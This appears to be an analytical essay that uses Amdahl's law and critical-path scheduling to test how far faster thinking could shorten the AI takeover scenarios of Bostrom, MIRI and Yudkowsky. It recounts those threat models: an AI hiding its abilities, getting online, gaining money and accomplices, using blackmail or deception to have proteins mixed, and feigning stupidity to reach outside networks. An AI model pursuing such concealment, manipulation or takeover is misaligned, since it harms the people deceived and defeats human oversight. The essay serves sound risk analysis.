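# How much of an AI takeover plan could faster thinking shorten? The assumptions behind published arguments

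## How much faster thinking can shorten a plan

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence takes control of the world from humans. Researchers who worry about a takeover usually have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Several have described how such an AI might take over, in scenarios that last anywhere from days to years. The best known of the short scenarios, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, takes about a week.

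The short timetables seem plausible largely because computers are fast. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person gets through a year of human thinking in under nine hours. But a plan to overpower humanity also requires somebody to deliver parts, run experiments, build factories and persuade people, and faster thinking does not by itself make a parcel arrive sooner. So the pace of the whole plan depends on what share of it is thinking rather than waiting, and writers often don't state that share.

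The same limit applies to building with concrete. Crump (2025), in *Concrete's Greatest Weakness*, explains that concrete stiffens within a few hours and reaches roughly 75% of its final strength in a week, but that engineers usually base their designs on its strength after 28 days. If a builder spends 12 days on drawings and scheduling, pours a floor, and then waits 28 days before loading it, the job takes 40 days. If the builder could plan instantly, the job would still take 28 days, so infinitely fast thinking would make it only about 1.4 times faster. The builder also can't safely skip the wait. In 1973, workers on the Skyline Plaza tower near Washington removed the supports from under floors that had cured slowly in the cold, and the collapse killed 14 people.

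The *baseline*, T₀, is the time the plan would take at human thinking speed, here 40 days. The *accelerable fraction*, f, is the share of the baseline that faster thinking can shorten, here 12/40, or 0.3. The *thinking speedup*, s, is how many times faster than a human the AI thinks. The *remaining time* is the part of the plan that faster thinking cannot shorten, here 28 days.

### Amdahl's law

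With those quantities, the new duration T of the plan is

T = T₀[(1 − f) + f/s]

The first term is the waiting time, which faster thinking doesn't change. The second is the thinking time divided by the speedup, s. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and T approaches (1 − f)T₀, so the total speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f). The builder finishes in 29.2 days with s = 10 and in 28.01 days with s = 1,000, so a further hundredfold gain in thinking speed saves little more than a day.

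The formula comes from computing, where it is called Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl wanted to show that joining many processors together would bring disappointing gains. Amdahl (1967) observed that for about ten years some 40% of the instructions in production runs had gone on "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors worked on the rest. The paper contains no equations, but Microsoft's *Amdahl's Law* (2005), a blog post, gives the law in the form above, with the same letters f and s. The post notes that the law is only a weighted average, which is why it applies to builders as well as to processors.

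This limit matters most for claims of very large speedups. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, plots the speedup from 1,024 processors against the share of work that has to run in sequence. With no such work the speedup is 1,024. With 1% it falls to 91, and with 4% to 24. Similarly, a plan can't be shortened a thousandfold if even 1% of its original duration is waiting that faster thinking can't reduce.

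### The critical path

Amdahl's formula treats a plan as a single sequence of steps, but real projects have many sequences running in parallel. The *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, sets a project's minimum duration. The chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the method for finding it in the late 1950s. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) treats deliveries as jobs and gives every job a "crash duration", a minimum time that no amount of money or labour can shorten. In the method's first live test, on a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical, and only seven of the 156 design and delivery items were.

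Speeding up a job that is off the critical path saves no time. Kelley and Walker note that as planners shorten the critical jobs, more of the other jobs become critical. Suppose a design takes ten months, and steel ordered on the first day takes six months to arrive. Even an instantaneous design would leave a six-month wait for the steel, so f is 0.4, although it appears to be 1 because the design is the whole critical path at human speed. (For parallel chains like these, Amdahl's formula gives the right limit but not the right durations at intermediate speeds.) An estimate of f therefore has to include waits that go unnoticed now because human thinking takes longer.

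Something similar may already be happening in laboratories. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are self-reported estimates, and f can't be calculated from a backlog, but a backlog is what one would expect if ideas now arrive faster than researchers can test them.

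### Working back from a claimed duration

A writer who describes a takeover often says how long it takes and gives some hint of how long humans would need for the same work. That is enough to recover the missing fraction. Dividing Amdahl's formula by T₀ gives T/T₀ = 1 − f(1 − 1/s), and so

f = (1 − T/T₀)/(1 − 1/s)

When s is very large, the denominator is almost 1, so f is roughly the share of the baseline that has been cut. The figures below are for plans that finish in one week.

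| Baseline | f needed when s is very large | Smallest s that allows one week, even with no waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.767 | 4.3 |
| 1 year | 0.981 | 52 |
| 30 years | 0.9994 | about 1,565 |
| 100 years | 0.9998 | about 5,200 |

The last column is there because f cannot exceed 1. If the formula returns a larger number, the claimed duration is impossible at that thinking speed. At s = 1,000, for example, thirty years of pure thought would still take eleven days, so no plan with a thirty-year baseline fits into a week.

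The table also shows how much f depends on the baseline. In every row the physical part of the plan may take up to seven days, yet f rises from 0.77 to 0.9998 only because the baseline gets longer. For a technology that nobody has built, the baseline is a guess. Two people who agree exactly about what an AI would have to wait for can disagree about f because one thinks humans would need thirty years and the other a hundred. Conversely, the same f can correspond to very different waits. An f of 0.98 leaves about a week of waiting in a one-year plan and about seven months in a thirty-year plan. It is often better to argue about the remaining time in days. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), a paper on specialised chips, gives the same quantity as the minimum runtime of a program when a chip can speed up only part of it.

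### When the planner changes the plan

The fraction f depends on the plan, and a planner can choose a different plan. The builder, for example, could order a stronger concrete mix. In Crump's example, a floor needs a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch, and a mix designed for 5,000 should reach that strength in just over a week. If that takes eight days, the new plan takes 20 days at human speed, 12 of them spent thinking. This doubles f to 0.6, and an instant thinker would finish in eight days.

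Comparing those eight days with the original 40 gives 0.8, which isn't the accelerable fraction of either plan because it combines the gains from thinking faster and from buying better concrete. The same can happen with a takeover scenario whenever its author compares an AI's quick route with the slow route humans would have taken. A very high implied f may therefore partly reflect a belief about which shortcuts exist.

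Computer scientists have disputed for decades whether the split between serial and parallel work is fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split among the premises that modern machines no longer satisfy, and the paper on specialised chips recommends redesigning algorithms to enlarge the part that a chip can accelerate. Gustafson argued that people with more computing power do not keep running the same task. On three physics simulations with 0.4 to 0.8% serial work, Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, where Amdahl's law would permit roughly 110 to 200. The team enlarged the problems to fill the machine, which increased the parallel work but left the serial work about the same.

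Gustafson's argument only partly applies to a takeover plan, because his users solved larger problems in the same time, while a planner who has to finish before anyone reacts needs the same result sooner. The time spent waiting therefore still limits the speedup until someone finds a plan that requires less of it.

A very capable planner might find a faster substitute for a slow step. A commenter on Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay that uses the law to criticize a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, offers an analogy. The commenter imagines evolution, whose own methods take millions of years, doubting that humans could build a flying machine far heavier than any bird within a thousand. Humans managed it, the commenter argues, because they never considered a method that takes a million years. Newman replied that the AI systems in question are, by definition,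 not yet fully superintelligent and may lack the skill to work around their own weak spots. The analogy makes it plausible that f can rise a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular step has a faster substitute. Substitutes also tend to have drawbacks. For instance, calcium chloride makes concrete cure faster, but it can also speed up the corrosion of the steel inside.

### Faster thinking and more thinkers

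An AI developer could use extra computing power to run one mind faster or to run more copies of it, and these affect a schedule differently. More copies help when the work can be divided. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents working for people. In its model, the agents can share the routine subtasks, but a human who thinks sequentially must do the novel part, so the speedup has a ceiling even with unlimited agents. The paper also cites Brooks's law, a software engineering rule that adding people to a late project makes the communication burden grow with the square of the size of the team. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from 45 to 190.

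Faster thinking can shorten even a task that cannot be divided among workers, as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. If AI researchers were thirty times as numerous as human ones and thought thirty times as fast, they would supply 900 times the labour. On an indivisible task the extra copies would contribute nothing, but the task would still get done thirty times sooner. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. That doubt is about the number of agents and leaves open what a single much faster mind could do.

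Having more thinkers can shorten physical work when parts of it can be done at the same time. If a project needs ten month-long experiments that do not depend on each other, enough thinkers with enough laboratories can run them all in the same month. They cannot do this when each experiment is a *physical round*, one cycle of making something, testing it and learning from the result, and each round depends on the result of the last. Ten such rounds take ten months, however many thinkers there are. A shortage of space or workers can also prevent work from being done in parallel. Kelley and Walker mention a job that could in principle use ten workers but has room for five, and a project that needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, which lengthened its critical path by about 20%.

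### Three ways to handle physical delay

Any argument that an AI could overpower humanity must account for the time its plan spends waiting, and one option is to claim that the plan needs very little. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, contrasts an AI clever enough to get nanotechnology right on the first attempt with one that would need long trial and error. The difference matters because physical feedback can be slow. A programmer who compiles code gets detailed error messages within milliseconds, while an AI that hires a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory waits far longer to learn anything. If thinking can replace the trials, the plan loses most of its physical rounds and f is close to 1. Evidence that even excellent designers need to test their designs counts against the assumption that an AI could work out so much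 without observation.

A plan with many physical steps can also be shortened by replacing the slow steps with fast ones. For example, an AI might use machinery that copies itself in hours where humans would spend years building factories. The dispute is equally about whether such fast methods exist and how long it would take to get the first of them, since that early work has to rely on ordinary deliveries and laboratories.

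An argument for AI takeover can also do without speed. An AI that stays hidden, or that people continue to trust, can wait for slow physical steps such as concrete curing. If its advantage holds for ten years, a low f delays its victory but doesn't prevent it, so Amdahl's law is no objection. Anyone making this argument must then explain why nobody would notice the AI or manage to stop it in those ten years.

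## What arguments from thinking speed assume about the physical world

A very fast mind is usually called a *speed superintelligence*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines it as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

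These figures come from simple multiplication. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-hour afternoon contains 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million times, an eight-hour day contains about 900 years. The conversion is fair for a philosophy thesis, because the student does little except read, think and write, so f is close to one. But if half of a five-year cell biology thesis is spent waiting for cultures to grow and instruments to come free, f is 0.5, and a student who thinks 10,000 times faster still needs two and a half years. The conversions are right for what Bostrom calls "intellectual work". Anyone who applies them to technology or a takeover must also show that the rest of the work goes faster.

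### What a fast mind does while it waits

At 10,000 times human speed, a one-day wait lasts about 27 subjective years. Bostrom illustrates this speed with a dropped teacup, which such a mind could watch falling for several hours, though for a one-metre drop an hour and a quarter is more accurate. An AI waiting a day for a delivery could spend those 27 years planning. But once it can finish all its planning before the delivery arrives, going from 10,000 to a million times human speed doesn't make the plan finish any sooner.

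Bostrom recognised that the outside world would be a nuisance to a fast mind and suggested two ways around this. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, summarises them as being virtual or being very tiny. A fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, for example by living in virtual reality and earning money in the information economy. Or it could handle physical objects with nanoscale manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that a system's characteristic frequency is inversely proportional to its length. By that rule, an arm that could keep up with a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would be about 70 micrometres long, roughly the width of a hair.

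Both suggestions would raise f, but it's not obvious how far. An AI can write software at its own pace, but it still has to wait for the people it wants to hire or persuade to answer their email. Somebody has to make the first tiny arms with ordinary tools, and working faster with them won't make a cell that divides once a day divide any sooner. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a signal to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as the flight does now, so Bostrom expects very fast minds that work together to move into the same building.

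### Takeoff and the length of a lead

Bostrom defines *takeoff* as the period in which a machine goes from human-level general intelligence to intelligence vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He considers a slow takeoff improbable. He bases this on the idea that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement.

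In one worked example, outside effort c stays constant, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the AI's capability, and the AI eventually adds its own effort, equal to I. The growth rate is then

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Bostrom sets his model so that capability doubles every 18 months before the AI contributes. After the crossover, the point where the AI's own effort matches everyone else's, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover.

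The equation implies that, by the end of that run, the doubling from 500-fold to 1,000-fold takes about 19 hours. A week's wait for more chips before that doubling would last almost nine times as long as the doubling itself. The equation has no term for such waits, although one could count them as recalcitrance. Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration and concedes that it is unclear how hard adding hardware would be, so he doesn't exclude a slow takeoff.

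*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, objects that a superintelligence would need new technologies, and that developing them requires experiments on real physical systems, which computing power doesn't speed up. The superintelligence would also need factories, energy, raw materials, lawyers and permits, which the essay expects to take "many years or even decades". *Superintelligence 6* reports a similar argument from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that faster thought will soon have to wait for slower processes.

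Part of this objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument. He defines a takeoff as a gain in intelligence, and an AI might achieve much of that gain by rewriting software on existing computers. Factories and permits matter more at the next stage, when the AI tries to use its intelligence to gain control of the world. The objection is serious at that stage, but the estimate of decades doesn't follow from it, because the time needed for experiments and construction depends on what the plan needs to build.

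Bostrom's argument for that next stage relies on a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his example, two projects each take a year, rather than days, to go from human level to strong superintelligence. Each reaches the crossover after nine months and finishes three months later. One starts six months before the other, so it finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable its rival and make its control permanent.

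Physical waiting slows both projects, so it doesn't by itself remove the lead. But the leader has to do something decisive before its rival catches up, and in this example it is the only strong superintelligence for six months. The time remaining in its plan must therefore be shorter than the lead. Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union and finds leads ranging from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The lead for the fission bomb was 49 months.

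If a plan would take humans thirty years and an AI's thinking time is negligible, the plan needs an f of about 0.83 to finish within a 60-month lead. A six-month lead requires 0.983, a one-month lead 0.997, and finishing in a week 0.9994. Bostrom's argument about leads therefore leaves room for far more waiting than a scenario that ends in a week, particularly if the AI can also slow its rival down by breaking into the rival's computers.

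### The phase without a stated length

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* describes an AI takeover in four phases. In the first, human researchers build an AI that can improve itself. In the second, the AI improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. In the third, covert preparation, it hides its abilities, gets onto the internet if it is not already online, acquires money and computers, and finds robots or human helpers to act for it. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly, perhaps beginning with a strike against humanity.

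Most of the deliveries, purchases and persuasion happen in the covert phase. Bostrom doesn't give its length, which could be a week or ten years. He suggests that the AI might let a self-replicating weapon spread around the world at undetectable concentrations before activating it, and faster thinking would not speed up the spread. He does give a time for construction in the last phase, when nanotechnology factories might cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities "within days or weeks". That figure assumes machinery that already works at molecular speed. But the AI would already be sure of winning by then, so it would win even if the construction took decades.

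In this sequence, the AI can tolerate delays as long as nobody notices or stops it. Bostrom seems more worried that the AI might have no way to act at all, and answers that a single willing accomplice would probably be enough for the covert phase. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he writes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a matching gain in power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis asks whether the machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but not much more control over the world. His doubt challenges the accomplice claim more directly than any estimate of f does, because it concerns whether the plan would work rather than how long it would take.

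### Two hundred years in a week

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a shorter version of the argument in *The Problem*. *The Problem* asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. It says this nation would make another two hundred years of scientific progress every week. Since 10,000 weeks are about 192 years, the figure is about right for thinking time, but it is right for progress only if f is one.

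MIRI concedes early on that thinking faster doesn't speed up everything by the same amount. Developing technology often requires cycles of testing, and a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because of the traffic and the time in the shop. For example, if an hour-long trip includes twenty minutes of driving, the faster car cuts it to just over forty minutes.

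The concession makes the timeline much longer. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a conflict for the same reason that a twenty-first-century army would beat an eleventh-century one, which is about a thousand years of technology. At two hundred years a week, the AI gains that lead in five weeks. If f is 0.999, it needs a little over a year, and if f is 0.99, about ten years. Ten years would still be astonishingly fast for a millennium of progress, and a much smaller lead might be enough to win, but people would have a lot of time to notice.

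MIRI replies that good thinkers find ways to test less. Programmers at Google try several designs a day because tests are cheap, whereas the designers of a space probe plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. Every physical test would seem slow to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, so it would approach every project the way the probe's designers do. MIRI also expects it to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which could run experiments and build things much faster than human-scale equipment.

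The incentive in MIRI's reply is real, because a planner that experiences a one-day test as a 27-year wait would gain by spending a few subjective years thinking of a way to avoid it. But MIRI doesn't say how many tests a year of thought can replace. A project with a hundred week-long physical rounds takes nearly two years, and to finish it in a week the planner has to eliminate ninety-nine of them. Space probes suit the argument unusually well because physicists understand orbits and vacuum thoroughly, yet engineers still test the hardware by shaking and freezing it before launch.

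The argument also shifts from faster thinking to better thinking. Bostrom separates the two, reserving "quality superintelligence" for a mind that is vastly smarter and not merely quicker. MIRI's nation of human scientists is fast by definition, and MIRI adds that a real superintelligence would probably have better thoughts as well. The fast scientists could plan for centuries during a single experiment, but if the existing data are consistent with two answers, they would still have to wait for the result. An AI would probably have to be better at drawing conclusions from evidence to eliminate most of the tests, and a large s doesn't make it better at that.

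*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same position more briefly. It puts machine thinking at 10,000 times human speed or more on existing hardware. It accepts that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but says the slowdown "probably would not be much hindrance". The thinking speed does not support that conclusion, which depends on how long the physical tests would take.

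### Fast minds and slow instruments

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is an older, more tentative paper and a better place to look for support. In section 3.3, Yudkowsky discusses what an AI would gain from speed, and he spends much of the section arguing against his own position.

Yudkowsky suggests that time, as an economic resource, is the ability for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity and told others about it, and chains of that kind account for most of the difference between the twenty-first century and the eleventh. Computers can carry out very long chains of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had talked without a pause for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks, while a processor from 2013 performs about 10¹⁴ steps in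 a day. It is therefore natural to expect fast AIs to gain the advantages of a much older civilization. One objection he considers is that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and fast hands.

Yudkowsky grants that in some fields access to physical equipment would limit how much faster thinking could speed up research. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators, which are slow and expensive to build. Astronomers queue for telescopes, and if they all thought twice as fast they would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Smarter scientists might get more out of existing data, but merely faster ones wouldn't help in any obvious way. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, because the only limit there is how fast the researchers think.

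The argument's next step is that people have had little reason to build very fast instruments, because slow human brains would still have held everything back. If the instruments became the bottleneck, a rational agent would put its money and effort into making them faster. Yudkowsky cites the fact that most laboratories close overnight as evidence that brains are the bottleneck now. Particle accelerators are an exception, because physicists schedule every minute of their use.

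Investment can relieve a bottleneck, but it can't shorten a job below its crash duration, the minimum time the job takes however much is spent. Yudkowsky himself points out that better sensors and manipulators take a long time to build compared with rewriting an algorithm, so the need for them could slow an AI's otherwise rapid improvement.

He compares the brake to delayed neutrons. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. The chain reaction needed those late neutrons to keep growing, so the neutron level doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication from prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delaying that small fraction of neutrons therefore made the growth about 1,200 times slower. The brake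 fails if the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone, as it does in a bomb. The equivalent for an AI would be making enough progress with software and existing equipment that it didn't have to wait for new machines.

Yudkowsky then gives reasons to expect physical delays to slow an AI only a little. If an AI could work out protein structures by thought alone, he argues, advanced nanotechnology would probably follow soon afterwards. Laboratories can already make proteins to order, and scientists have collected huge amounts of data. He also thinks people should picture the AI as a whole human civilization in a box with slow internet access, rather than the fast spirit trapped in a statue that they imagine. It would draw every possible inference from its data and use its few connections to the outside to get faster ones. He concludes that such an AI may well spend time waiting for the physical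 world, but that the total "may not seem very large from outside".

### How long is "not very large"?

The conclusion depends on that last clause. Everything before it is compatible with an AI that thinks a million times faster than we do and spends three years waiting for equipment. The civilization in the box would try to get faster manipulators as quickly as possible, just as the astronomers would with their telescopes, but trying doesn't guarantee a short wait. Yudkowsky's argument also needs a quick route from ordinary equipment to something much better, and the one he names is protein design.

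He does indicate the length he has in mind in a joking footnote, where an AI complains that although it took over the world in four days by our clocks, it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-ordered proteins to arrive. The figures imply a thinking speed about 1.8 million times ours. The AI spends nearly all of the four days waiting for the delivery, so f is close to one only by comparison with a long human baseline. If humans would have needed thirty years, for example, f is 0.9996.

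Speed is less important to Yudkowsky's view than the joke makes it sound. If the AI thought a tenth as fast, it would wait two thousand subjective years instead of twenty thousand, and the proteins would still arrive on the same day. Elsewhere in the section, he doubts that faster hardware will be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion and expects more from better algorithms.

### Laboratories that close overnight

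The observation about laboratories is the nearest thing in the section to data on f. If a laboratory runs its equipment for twenty-four hours a day instead of eight, the work goes three times faster. If it also runs the equipment on weekends, the work goes 4.2 times faster than in a forty-hour week. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky describes the loss from scientists not working around the clock as "a small integer factor".

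Equipment also stands idle during the day while people think about what to do next, which raises the maximum possible speedup. If an instrument is in use for only one hour a day, continuous use would give a factor of 24. But for a laboratory to go a thousand times faster with the same equipment and the same number of runs, the instrument must currently be in use for no more than about 86 seconds a day. For a factor of 10,000, the limit is under nine seconds. Some equipment may be that idle, but the fact that a laboratory closes at night doesn't show that it is. Experiments can also continue after people leave, and biologists often go home because their bacteria need the night to grow.

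Buying more instruments avoids the limit only for experiments that don't depend on each other, and the instruments have to arrive first. So the overnight closures are decent evidence that faster thinkers would speed up most laboratories by a factor of three or four. They are not evidence for the further speedup of several hundred times that a takeover in days relies on.

### Mathematics and board games

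Some work does have an f close to one. MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so every test took place inside a computer. Mathematics, Yudkowsky's example of a field with no physical limit, could advance as quickly. For example, an AI might take three days to prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

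If mathematicians would have needed one more year to find the proof, f for the search is at least 0.992. If they would have needed ten more years, it is at least 0.9992. Both figures assume that the whole speedup came from faster thinking, including whatever the AI gained from a different style of reasoning or from many attempts at once. Any waiting during the search has to fit into the three days, however long mathematicians would have needed, and this limit matters most here.

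In mathematics, testing an idea is itself a piece of reasoning. An AI proposes a step and a program checks it, so a faster computer speeds up both. An AI may also propose a new drug in a minute, but then somebody has to make the molecule and test it in cells, later in animals and eventually in patients, and faster thinking doesn't make any of them respond sooner. Proposing more candidates per hour would mostly lengthen the queue for testing, similar to the backlog of untested hypotheses that researchers described to Google and MIT FutureTech.

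A proof found that quickly would show that an AI can greatly shorten the thinking in a takeover plan, but not how much of the plan consists of thinking. That share would be high for a plan that worked mainly through software, and much lower for one that began with inventing new machines.

### Which conclusions survive a lower f

If f for a takeover plan is only 0.9, faster thinking can shorten the plan at most tenfold. A plan that would take humans thirty years would then take an AI at least three years.

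Bostrom's conclusions hold up best. Three years is shorter than the United States' lead with the fission bomb but much longer than the Soviet Union's four-month lead with satellites, so a decisive strategic advantage is less certain but still possible. The covert takeover is also still possible if the AI can stay hidden or trusted for three years, which depends on how vigilant people are. A takeoff of hours or days also needs a high f, but only for the work of improving an AI.

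If faster thinking can speed up only 90% of the work (an f of 0.9), the AI makes about ten weeks of progress in a week, rather than MIRI's two hundred years. MIRI's expectation that a superintelligence would "very quickly" gain a decisive advantage no longer holds either. But MIRI also expects the AI to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike, and to prepare many attempts at once, of which only one has to work, so the AI can still win even if it is slow.

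Yudkowsky's conclusion is the most vulnerable to physical delays because it is itself a claim that little time remains. He estimates that powerful governments react within weeks or months, and three years of calendar time is very long by comparison. He could still be right even if almost every laboratory would hold a fast AI back for years, provided the AI could find one quick route to faster machinery, such as proteins delivered by courier. Without such a route, his argument shows only that the AI would be very well prepared by the time its equipment was ready.

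## The nanotechnology scenario and its one-week timetable

Yudkowsky's quick route leads to *molecular nanotechnology*, hypothetical machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. The scenario appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August, so the one-week timetable is now twenty years old.

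In the chapter, Yudkowsky answers people who think a fast mind is no great threat because it can't operate machinery faster than people can carry out its orders. He thinks they mistake a limit of present equipment for a law of nature. Molecules interact within trillionths of a second or less, and the engineer Eric Drexler, who developed the idea of molecular nanotechnology, had analysed tiny manipulators that would complete more than a million operations a second.

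The AI's goal would be what Yudkowsky calls *rapid infrastructure*, meaning any way of changing the physical world on a large scale in a short time. He argues that nanotechnology qualifies because its basic operations are fast and because the machines can copy themselves from atoms, which are precise parts in ready supply. Until the AI has rapid infrastructure, couriers and laboratories limit how fast events can move, and Yudkowsky guesses that this period would last a week. After that, events can move at the AI's pace.

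### Five steps in a week

In this scenario, the AI first solves protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails its designs to online laboratories, which make the molecules and send them out by courier. It uses payment, blackmail or deception to get somebody to receive the packages and mix the contents. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions. That machine builds better machines, which build still better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

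| Step | Kind of work | Time Yudkowsky gives |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | Thinking | None |
| Manufacture and delivery | Waiting | 72 hours at the fastest suppliers |
| Finding and directing a helper | Thinking, then waiting for a person | None |
| Forming the first crude machine | Physical building | None |
| Building better machines, up to molecular nanotechnology | Physical building | None |
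| Whole plan | | "On the order of a week" |

Delivery is the only step given its own duration. It takes three of the seven days, a figure some suppliers boasted of at the time. That leaves four days for the helper's work, the first machine and all the later generations of machines.

The thinking takes almost none of the week. Yudkowsky argues that a brain running a million times faster than ours is physically possible, and at that speed thirty years of thought takes about sixteen minutes. He calculates that the week would contain 19,500 subjective years, though the exact figure is nearer 19,200 because he rounds a year of thought down to 31 seconds. As in the joke about the custom-ordered proteins, f is close to one only because the human baseline is so long.

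Yudkowsky counts the week from the moment when the AI "first became able to solve the protein folding problem". The week therefore excludes the time the AI takes to become that capable, including any time it needs to run experiments or acquire more computers.

### Three days outside, half a billion years inside

In 2008 Yudkowsky also published *That Alien Message*, a short story that tells the scenario from the AI's side, with humanity in the AI's role. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern. People gradually work out that they live in a simulation and that its slow-witted alien builders are sending them pictures, one every ten years. Humanity deduces its builders' physics and psychology, pretends to be stupid, and talks its way into getting access to the aliens' internet.

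The ending follows the chapter closely. Humanity solves the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, sends orders to their laboratories, and pays an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into machines that build a second stage, which builds a third. Humanity then has what the chapter calls rapid infrastructure, and the narrator says it can at last do things "at a reasonable speed".

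The aliens experience all this as three days, starting from when they begin to communicate, while for humanity it lasts half a billion years. That is a thinking speedup of about 60 billion, 60,000 times the figure in the chapter. Yudkowsky also gives a few intermediate times, which can be converted using this speedup.

| Stage in the story | Time for humanity | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
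| Learning the aliens' psychology and getting internet access | About 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Discovering their network protocols | About 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Solving their version of protein folding | About a century | About a twentieth of a second |
| Everything else | Nearly all of the half a billion years | More than 71 hours |

If humanity thought a thousand times more slowly, the scientific breakthrough would take just under a minute, and the aliens would still lose in about three days. The date of their defeat depends on the other 71 hours, which have to cover the break-ins, the laboratory work, the post and three generations of machines. Yudkowsky doesn't say how long each of these takes. Even the fastest suppliers in the chapter would need all three days to fill the first order, though alien laboratories may be quicker.

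Yudkowsky uses the short story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of the evidence he had, so it would be unfair to treat it as a schedule. The people in the story read a handful of alien physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the aliens did. This still bears on the timetable, because a mind that learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them. The people in the story need remarkably few, and they never have to reorder after a failed first batch.

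### How many rounds fit into a week

The chapter's outline also assumes about one physical round. It contains one order, one delivery and one mixing, and no step fails.

The table below shows how the waiting adds up if each round depends on the result of the one before. It assumes that a round takes five days, with three for the supplier and two for the courier, the helper and a look at the outcome. It also assumes that humans would need thirty years for the whole project, and that the AI thinks so fast that its own thinking time is negligible. The last column gives the total if a round takes two weeks instead.

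| Physical rounds | Waiting at 5 days a round | f | Largest possible speedup | Waiting at 14 days a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 0.9995 | About 2,200 times | 14 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 0.995 | About 220 times | 140 days |
| 100 | 500 days | 0.954 | About 22 times | 1,400 days |

An f of 0.954 means that faster thinking can remove more than 95% of a thirty-year research programme. The AI would still need 500 days, or about sixteen months, so this f is far too low for a takeover in days. Even a second five-day round would take the plan past a week.

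An AI could save time by trying several things at once. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways to shorten the wait for experiments. One is to take the ten best guesses about how things work and build something that will function whichever of them is true.

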